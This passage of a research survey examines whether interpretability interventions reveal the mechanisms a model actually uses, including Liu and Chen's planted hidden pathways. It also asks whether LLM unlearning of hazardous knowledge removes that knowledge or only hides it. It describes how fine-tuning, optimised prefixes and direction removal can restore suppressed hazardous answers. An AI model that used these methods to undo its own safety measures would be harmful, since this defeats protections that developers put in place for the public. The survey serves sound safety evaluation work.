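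Their toy network turns an input x into three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The activation h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant (always 0), and h₃ carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂, has the same effect. The source state is 4/√2 further along v than the base state, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although h₃ still holds the value for the base input. The swap turns the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, into a change in h₂, which normally never changes.

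Large models have many activation directions that don't affect later computation. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's last weight matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so each MLP has at least 2,304 independent directions of this kind. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name-completion task, where the model must continue a sentence with whichever of two names appeared only once. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Swapping the values along this direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders should make the model give the repeated name. They searched in the residual stream and in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task.

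| Part swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The lead is the difference between the two names' logits, and a reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name is ahead on average. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased the right name's lead, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of the lead. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the next weights ignore was removed. Much of the effect therefore depended on a part that has no effect by itself, as the illusion predicts. The residual-stream direction passed a similar test, in which its reduction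 of the lead fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, and Makelov and colleagues confirmed by other experiments that the model uses this direction.

Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers slightly change a weight matrix to make a model state a new fact. Earlier work had found that such edits can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the original fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may also work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights stored the original fact.

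### Illusion or latent structure

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information.

They argue first that the test for the illusion can reject a good direction. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along this remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion. But Makelov and colleagues define swaps with directions of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. Swapping along the remainder rescaled to length 1 moves the output all the way to 5. The misleading direction also passes the test, because only one direction affects this network's output and every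 remainder points along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test detects the illusion, although it does show how the illusion arises.

Wu and colleagues also make a more general point that doesn't depend on that calculation. Natural states vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores, so a direction that the model really uses may well lie partly in those ignored directions. If the effect disappears when that part is removed, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the direction is misleading. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

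The second objection is that the effect is small. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find anything. They point out that if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the name's lead falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the fall in the lead because circuits often have several components with the same role, and three that each removed half of the lead would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall is weaker, because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just make the model return one particular answer.

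On the use claim, the two sides are closer than their language suggests, because neither thinks that GPT-2 small relies on the direction in the MLP for this task. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two sides disagree about what to call an effect that an intervention can produce but the model doesn't produce by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the debate is resolved once researchers say what an explanation is for, because an explanation that misdescribes the model's usual computation may still help people predict and control the model.

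### Planted pathways

The dispute was hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knew which successful interventions had worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen created cases where the answer was known by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit measures a layer's input along one direction and activates only above a threshold, which Liu and Chen set higher than the value on any of their test prompts. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on those prompts, but an intervention may push the state over the threshold. If an intervention succeeds but the answer flips back when the pathways are turned off, the intervention worked through the planted pathways, which are the wrong mechanism.

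The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, as in "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. They planted four types of pathway:

- Silent pathways add new units that write to the output.
- Hijacked pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
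- In-range pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

In Liu and Chen's tests, looking for altered states far from the natural ones was a poor way to find wrong-mechanism successes. They scored distance measures by the chance that a wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural state scored above 0.5 in only 5 of 32 combinations of model, task and pathway, and never above 0.62. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores were between 0.20 and 0.32, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger change.

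Their own detector examines what happens after the altered state. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of activations on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention with every such neuron held within its range and calculate

hidden-pathway contribution = (margin − margin with neurons held in range) / typical natural margin,

where the margin is the chosen answer's lead over the alternative, and any negative result counts as zero. If the lead is 4, falls to 1 when the neurons stay in range, and is typically 2 on natural prompts, the contribution is 1.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for the first three types of pathway. This is partly by design, since those pathways push individual neurons out of range and the detector looks for exactly that.

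In-range pathways are the harder test, and scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A variant that first moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. It still did no better than guessing for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) and only slightly better in GPT-2 (0.57). Single scores are also noisy. Running one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed several of them by up to 0.21.

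DAS often used the planted pathways when they were available. Liu and Chen also tried a restricted DAS, which is barred from using the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model or the directions in which natural states vary most. This restriction removes much of the genuine signal, so any success is more suspicious. To see whether successes that rely on hidden pathways also arise naturally, they ran the same interventions on models without planted pathways and counted successes with a hidden-pathway contribution above 1.

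| Intervention and model | Successes that depend on unusual computation |
|---|---|
| DAS, pronouns, planted pathways of the first three types | 81–100% |
| DAS, agreement, planted pathways of the first three types | 0.2–76% |
| Standard interventions, unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia | 0–0.8% |
| Standard interventions, unmodified Qwen2.5-7B | 0% |
| Restricted DAS, unmodified Pythia-6.9B, one main direction excluded | 0% |
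| Restricted DAS, unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, agreement, one or four excluded | 30–32% |

The first two rows use the exact test of turning the pathways off, and the others use the detector. Together they suggest that DAS will use a convenient hidden pathway if there is one, but that the unmodified models seldom contain one that the detector can find. Restricted DAS succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of examples in Pythia-6.9B, and none of its 2,232 successes depended on neurons outside their natural range. These successes probably used genuine signal that the restriction had failed to exclude.

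Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. 49 of 154 agreement successes exceeded the threshold with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the correct mechanism and later layers may compensate when neurons are held in range. Successes were also uncommon, at about 6 per cent of attempts. With 32 directions excluded, only 2 of 55 successes were suspicious.

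An unmodified model could contain many in-range pathways and still produce low figures, because the check rarely detects them. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes of the first three types, but at most 2.6 per cent of those through in-range pathways. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it may miss effects that depend on attention.

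### When a part has more effect than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the learned direction in the residual stream changed the output more than the whole residual stream did (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). Such results are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of locating variables in models, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score from swapping the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that most of this excess comes from what DAS is trained to do, not from isolating the variable from everything that interferes with it.

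Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w record how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. If the response is linear, then

effect of the whole state = w·Δ,

effect of a direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ).

The effects of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state then has an effect of 1, while the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207 and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The variable changes only the first coordinate, but swapping along the halfway direction also moves the state by 0.354 along the second, where the two inputs don't differ. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the halfway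 direction represents the variable more cleanly.

With w = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe. Here the first coordinate is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

DAS training usually maximises the probability of the source input's answer, so it rewards a direction for having a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation by changing only the training objective. They began with the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the effect of replacing the entire input. Ordinary DAS typically produced between 1.64 and 3.00 times that effect there, depending on the model, across 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect, using the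 same starting directions, it typically came within 3 per cent.

They then mapped six models of up to a billion parameters, layer by layer. Ordinary DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. It also had a positive effect at 4,300 sites where the whole-state swap had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the input. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each site again removed most of the excess.

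Liu and Chen, by contrast, found almost no suspicious successes in unmodified models, including GPT-2 small, which both teams studied. The results probably differ partly because Liu and Chen counted only interventions that changed the answer, and most of the effects at those 4,300 sites are too small to do so. Attention is probably another reason. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention at its values from the base run, three-quarters of the total DAS effect at those sites disappeared. A direction can make the last token attend more to a position than it normally would, while every MLP neuron stays within its usual range.

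Tanyel and Ayvaz propose using the whole-state swap as a reference for every learned effect. It requires no training, so it can't select a convenient pathway. Their check has three steps:

1. Swap the whole state at the site alone, then measure how much this swap adds to the effect of swapping one other part of the sentence. Use the larger of the two effects as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
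3. If the reference shows no positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention fixed. The whole check takes at most five altered runs per test pair.

The check identifies the direction in GPT-2's MLP as suspect, because its effect is 46.7 per cent, compared with −8 per cent for the whole activation. It would miss the misleading direction in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't detect a direction that has the right size of effect for the wrong reason.

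A reference of zero can also be misleading, because if three positions hold the same information and any one of them is enough, swapping one or two changes nothing, even though the model may use all three. A whole-state swap isn't perfectly natural either, since a state from the source run may not fit the base run's states at other positions. In Pythia-410M, swapping the states at two words of a film review changed the output about 1.2 times as much as replacing the whole review.

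### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often want to know which algorithm a model runs and which components run it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests allow only one answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit by removing all other neurons and connections and checking the outputs.

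Eighty-five circuits in the network gave every answer correctly. On average, each had about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations. A second analysis started from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and the other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second. There were 159 ways to match parts of the network to the steps of one of these algorithms with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

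The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Many of these interpretations probably overlap a great deal, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. But the two XOR algorithms involve different intermediate steps, so some interpretations do differ in substance.

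These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, so researchers who find one that works usually don't know how many others would also work.

A circuit that can do a task alone is *sufficient* for it, but the full model may not rely on that circuit. Similarly, knowing that either of an organisation's two accountants could do its accounts isn't enough to work out which one does them.

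### Which use claims survive

The critique affects some claims about what the model uses more than others, depending on how precisely each claim locates what is used and how much searching went into finding it.

| Claim about the chemistry assistant | What the critique leaves | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer depends on the state at this layer and position. | Largely intact, because the swapped-in state is one the model produced. | Swap the whole state. If nothing changes, check whether this swap adds to the effect of swapping other positions. |
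| It reads whether a compound is an alcohol from this direction. | Open until the effect has been compared with that of the whole state. | Use new compounds, compare with the whole state, and repeat with later neurons in range and attention fixed. |
| These components are its circuit for boiling points. | Usually only that they are one sufficient circuit. | Ablate the circuit in the full model, and look for rival circuits. |
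| Moving the state along this direction changes its answer. | Intact, but this is a claim about control and not about use. | Repeat in varied contexts. |

The claim about the alcohol direction is the most open to doubt, because the same search that finds the direction can also create the effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the direction without optimising its effect on the output, for example by taking the average difference between states for alcohols and states for other compounds. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's maps, such directions had roughly the same effect as the whole state. Some risk remains, since Grant and colleagues' hidden unit responded to an average difference, but no training process had selected these directions for opening a pathway.

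The search can also penalise unusual downstream activity. When Liu and Chen did this in GPT-2, the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. When they barred DAS from the genuine signal, the penalty made false successes rarer but did not eliminate them. The success rate fell from 66 to 17 per cent with hijacked pathways, but only from 34.5 to 30 per cent with distributed ones. For the first three types of pathway, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still went through the planted units. Even with the penalty, a search restricted to the wrong part of a model can produce a convincing result.

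Most of this evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters that had no training as assistants. Liu and Chen did compare a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model with its instruction-tuned version, and found suspicious successes in 0 of 591 cases for the base model and 1 of 599 for the tuned one. They gave both models plain text, without the chat format that a deployed assistant would receive.

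## Fine-tuning as a test of whether unlearning removed knowledge

A developer who discovers that the chemistry assistant knows how to make a nerve agent could try to remove that knowledge before release with an unlearning method, which trains the model a little further. Afterwards the assistant fails questions about nerve agents, either because the knowledge is gone or because something now suppresses it. To find out which, researchers run a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether the answers return. The test is meant to show whether the unlearned model still stores the knowledge, but the evidence comes from a relearned copy.

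### What unlearning does

Unlearning methods use a forget set, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set, such as papers on general biology. A simple one, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

loss = −(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set),

where α sets how strongly the training protects the retained material. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with a penalty on agreeing with the forget set. Representation misdirection (RMU) works on internal states. It pushes them towards a random direction when the text comes from the forget set, and holds them near their old values otherwise. All three methods aim at what the model does with certain texts, and none of them checks what the weights still hold.

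Researchers also mean different things by "removed". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular training examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Suppose fifty documents give the boiling point of a compound and someone asks a developer to delete one of them. A model trained without that document could still give the boiling point, so a perfectly untrained model should be able to give it too. Recovering the boiling point in a relearning test therefore shows a failure only if the developer meant to remove the fact itself, which is usually the aim with dangerous knowledge.

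### "It came back quickly, so it was still there"

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The model scored 64.4 per cent before unlearning. For comparison, the team also trained a version to refuse such questions. They counted the option to which each version gave the highest probability as its answer.

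| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| A fixed prefix before every question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing one direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

After unlearning with RMU, fine-tuning on just ten examples of material the developer meant to keep restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The model answered about 400 more questions correctly, and ten passages of general biology can hardly contain all those answers. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

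*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later critique, attributes the 62.4 per cent to five retain-set examples, but in Łucki and colleagues' table it comes from five forget-set examples. The two sets give almost the same score, but forget-set examples are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because they might teach some of the knowledge being tested.

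The method in the last row involves no training. Removing a direction from the model's internal states may open a hidden pathway, but the result is still good evidence that the weights held the information, because a pathway can't produce the right answers to hundreds of varied questions without it. The team found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the earlier one, which might have leaked some information from the earlier model, but they used the same direction in each layer for every question, which limits how much could have leaked.

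### Information injection

Feng and colleagues object that a relearning test may itself teach the model what it was meant to detect, a problem called information injection. They used TOFU, a collection of facts about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU was written, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, then tested it on other questions from the collection. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have known any of the facts beforehand. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations between the questions; for example, the right options might tend to be more detailed than the wrong ones.

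If a model that never saw the forget set improves after such training, improvement alone can't show that an unlearned model had kept anything. But Phi-1.5 was trained on at least ten times as many examples as Łucki and colleagues used in their smallest tests, and those examples were questions in the same format as the evaluation. The experiment shows that relearning tests need a control, but not that ten passages of general biology taught the RMU model 400 answers. A useful check would be whether the recovered questions are the ones the model answered correctly before unlearning, since spurious cues wouldn't be expected to favour those questions.

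Feng and colleagues' second objection concerns format. When they fine-tuned unlearned models on the retain set, recovery tended to take fewer examples if the text had the same format as the unlearning data, either multiple-choice questions or full documents. Results also depended on the scoring method. Fine-tuned models regained their old accuracy when the team compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when it compared the probabilities of the full answers, particularly after NPO. With the optimised prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9 per cent by letter and 26.3 per cent when it had to generate the answer.

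This weakens the ability claim, that someone could get usable answers out of the model, more than it weakens the storage claim. Picking the right letter on unfamiliar questions far more often than chance also requires information about the answers, unless the options reveal them.

### How much can a prompt teach?

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. The prefix in Łucki and colleagues' test was a string of 100 tokens, which an algorithm chose so that the unlearned model would answer a few sample questions correctly. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the string can carry up to

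100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

A four-way answer takes two bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate the information needed for 55 per cent accuracy on 1,300 questions as

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

Since the prefix has room for that much, they argue, it may contain the answers.

The estimate of 1,430 bits is too high, because it charges for every correct answer even though guessing gets a quarter of them right for free. If the answers are random and independent, information theory gives a minimum for 55 per cent accuracy of

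2 − H(0.55) − 0.45 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2 − 0.993 − 0.713 ≈ 0.29 bits per question,

where H(0.55) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which of the three other options is correct when it is wrong. For 1,300 questions this comes to about 380 bits. The prefix could hold almost four times that, so on capacity alone the objection is stronger than Feng and colleagues made it.

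The tokens may have room for the answers, but they can't supply answers that the algorithm had no information about when it chose them. The algorithm had fewer than ten questions to work with, and their answers amount to less than 20 bits. Łucki and colleagues used six questions, or 12 bits. No choice of tokens can turn those 12 bits into 380 bits about other questions, so the rest must have come from somewhere else.

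The obvious source of the answers is the unlearned model's own weights, and if they came from there, the storage claim is true. They could also have come from the model before unlearning, because the algorithm also rewarded prefixes that made the unlearned model's internal states resemble the earlier model's. But it compared the two on the sample questions, which is a poor way to pass on the answers to more than a thousand others. The third possible source is a pattern in the test. The figure of 380 bits assumes that the answers follow no pattern. If the longest option were usually right, a prefix could convey that rule in a few bits and raise the score on every question. The calculation therefore rules out a hidden answer key copied from the sample questions, but not the kind of spurious cue that Feng and colleagues found in TOFU.

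They also ran an experiment to show that a prefix can inject knowledge. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model with seven questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the ordinary Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The overfitted model knew the answers, so the prefix could have passed on information about them. But the ordinary model had never undergone unlearning and already knew some of this biology, so the prefix may only have helped it to use what it knew. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to try the prefix on a model that had never learned the material.

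### Training on some facts, testing on others

A better reply to the injection objection is to choose training material that can't contain the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. If the correct answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

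I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an unlearned model's weights give any hint that the year was 1948 and not 1949, the information is still there.

Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
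2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts, called T.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, called V.

The facts in T can't teach the facts in V. But if unlearning has given the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, training on T may undo the tendency, and V comes back as well. Deeb and Roger report

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the earlier model after the same training.

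Giving both models the same training is a sensible precaution, since any benefit from practising the format should help both.

The experiments applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using plain text for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the test. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent.

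The 88 per cent recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the model scored 64 per cent before unlearning. A recovery rate of 88 per cent then means a score of about 56 per cent, but a model that knew nothing would score 25 per cent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 39 per cent. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model has still regained about 80 per cent of what it lost.

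Deeb and Roger also checked whether facts can leak from T to V, using randomly generated birth years for made-up people. A model that had never learned these birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent on V after training on T. This is slightly better than guessing, but it is the best result from many training settings, measured on only 314 test answers, so chance could explain the difference.

When Deeb and Roger taught a model these birthdays and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. The RMU result is perhaps the cleanest evidence in the study, because the control rules out leakage on these facts. No such control was possible for the real-world facts, which the model already knew, so their independence depends on how Deeb and Roger chose and filtered the questions. They suspect that the low rates arose because facts learned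 in a short round of fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. If so, tests on invented facts, such as TOFU's, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

They also built a case where they knew the knowledge was still in the weights. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and training on T brought it back to 83 per cent.

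The test requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as writing code, where practice on some problems helps with others. It also assumes that unlearning suppresses the facts through a shared mechanism. If unlearning hid each fact separately, training on T would recover only T.

Only some researchers have adopted this design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same split as its standard test. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) still fine-tunes on the forget set itself and treats the result as a measure of "true forget quality", and *BLADE* (2026) does the same with TOFU. Fine-tuning on the forget set may show how easily someone who has the material could restore it, but it can't show whether the model remembered the material or learned it again.

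### Unrelated training data

Researchers can also fine-tune the model on texts less closely related to the unlearned subject. An early study, *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (2024), found that a small and loosely related set of texts could reverse unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on texts about biology restores forgotten answers about cybersecurity, and vice versa. Biology texts seem unlikely to teach a model about cybersecurity, which suggests that unlearning had not removed the knowledge.

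A small study on the forum LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, went further by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. It tested six unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had scored 73.2 per cent on hazardous biology before unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology, before and after maths training | General knowledge, before and after |
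|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

Mathematics problems contain no biology, so the RMU result is very hard to explain as the training adding biology knowledge. The gradient-difference model, however, had been guessing on everything, and the training repaired its general competence, so its higher biology score is weak evidence about its biology knowledge in particular.

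The study also examined the text that models produced with their correct answers after an internal direction was removed. For the two RMU-type models, the reasoning supported only 40 to 47 per cent of newly correct answers, but it also supported only 60 to 63 per cent of answers that had been correct all along. Much of the bad reasoning was therefore a defect of the unlearned models, not a sign of false recovery.

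Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, studied why unlearned knowledge returns. They estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. After unlearning, the neurons that had supported the answer mostly kept their influence, while others had begun to suppress the answer. Further training can disrupt this suppression, allowing the model to produce the answer again.

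Before relearning, their unlearned models scored 0 per cent on the forgotten questions. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, so a model could rise to that level without recovering any knowledge. After training on general instructions, every version of their Llama model scored between 13 and 33 per cent, so we can't tell from those scores whether any knowledge was recovered. After training on a tenth of the forget set, the version unlearned with gradient ascent, which maximises error on that set, scored 68 per cent on the rest, well above guessing.

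### Fast compared with what?

Many studies say that unlearned models relearn "quickly" without making a comparison. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sort the outcomes of unlearning by whether relearning restores the forgotten material and whether unlearning also damaged everything else. After a single request to forget, one typical method lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71, and relearning brought it back to about 77. Accuracy on the retained material fell only modestly, and they class the outcome as reversible and non-catastrophic. They found the ideal outcome, targeted forgetting that relearning doesn't reverse, extremely hard to achieve, and report one case that seems to qualify.

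In the single-request experiments, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the whole forget set. With enough of this training, a model that had never seen the material would also reach the old score, so "reversible" in their sense doesn't imply that the knowledge was still there. Their separate evidence that it was still there is that the models' internal states had changed little. Recovery was fastest with the forget set and slower with retained or unrelated text, which is what we would expect if part of the recovery with the forget set were ordinary learning.

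Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean at about the same rate as that model.

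Two models can behave almost identically and still differ in what their weights store, and a relearning test can reveal the difference. It is less clear whether the bilingual model retained vocabulary and grammar, or only some internal features that make any Korean text easier to learn. A head start in relearning shows that something useful survived, but showing that particular facts survived requires a test like Deeb and Roger's.

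### When nothing comes back

Suppose that the chemistry assistant still fails after fine-tuning. A developer would like to conclude that the knowledge is gone, but a broken model fails too. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, offer a way to tell resistance from collapse. For each weight, they measure how sensitive the model's prediction error is to small changes in that weight, and they compare the whole list F before and after unlearning:

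shift = 100% × ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖.

They calculate the shift on three kinds of text: the forgotten material, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. They class the update as globally destructive if the shift on general text is above 1 per cent and its ratio to the larger of the other two shifts is at least 0.75. For gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the three shifts were 4.2, 6.9 and 15.3 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. For RMU, they were 7.1, 6.0 and 0.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.03.

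They then gave 11 unlearned versions of this model the same relearning test on WMDP.

| State after unlearning | Accuracy recovered, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hardly changed | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed, general text mostly unaffected | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Globally destructive | 0 to 1.2 |

The first and last groups recovered the least, but that doesn't show their unlearning was secure. The models in the first group had forgotten nothing, so they had nothing to recover, and those in the last group had lost their general abilities along with the biology. RMU, which looked selective, recovered 27.4 points.

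Ataee and Triantafillou chose the measure's three-quarters threshold after seeing a gap in their own data, and it classifies RMU differently on different models. They also say that a change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. An ordinary test of general knowledge identified the same collapsed models, so a developer could get much of the measure's benefit by reporting general accuracy next to every relearning result. Collapse can also mislead in the other direction, as with the gradient-difference model that regained biology only because mathematics training had repaired the whole model.

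Even in a healthy model, failure to recover information is evidence only about the test used. Deeb and Roger define success by the worst case over every possible attack, but researchers can try only a few, and the choice can greatly change the result. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from an RMU model's internal states, the best layer gave 31.8 per cent accuracy, which suggested the knowledge had been removed, but fine-tuning on five examples gave 62.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that after some severe unlearning, fine-tuning recovered information where adversarial prompts, worked examples and reduced numerical precision all failed. Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning itself difficult, but Deeb and Roger recovered the information from a model treated with one of these, RepNoise, after a wider search of training settings.

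*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports one of the more promising results. On one topic, its unlearned model initially answered none of 20 questions correctly, and training it on some of the forgotten facts recovered little beyond those facts. In an independent-facts test, we would expect this result if the method had removed the facts, but also if it had hidden each one separately.

In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) give evidence from image classifiers that fine-tuning can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. They made classifiers forget a whole class of images, and ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples mostly failed to restore it. But pictures of the forgotten class still formed a cluster in the classifiers' internal states. Accuracy on the class returned when they replaced its final-layer weights with the average internal state for a few such pictures, or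 with the internal state for just one.

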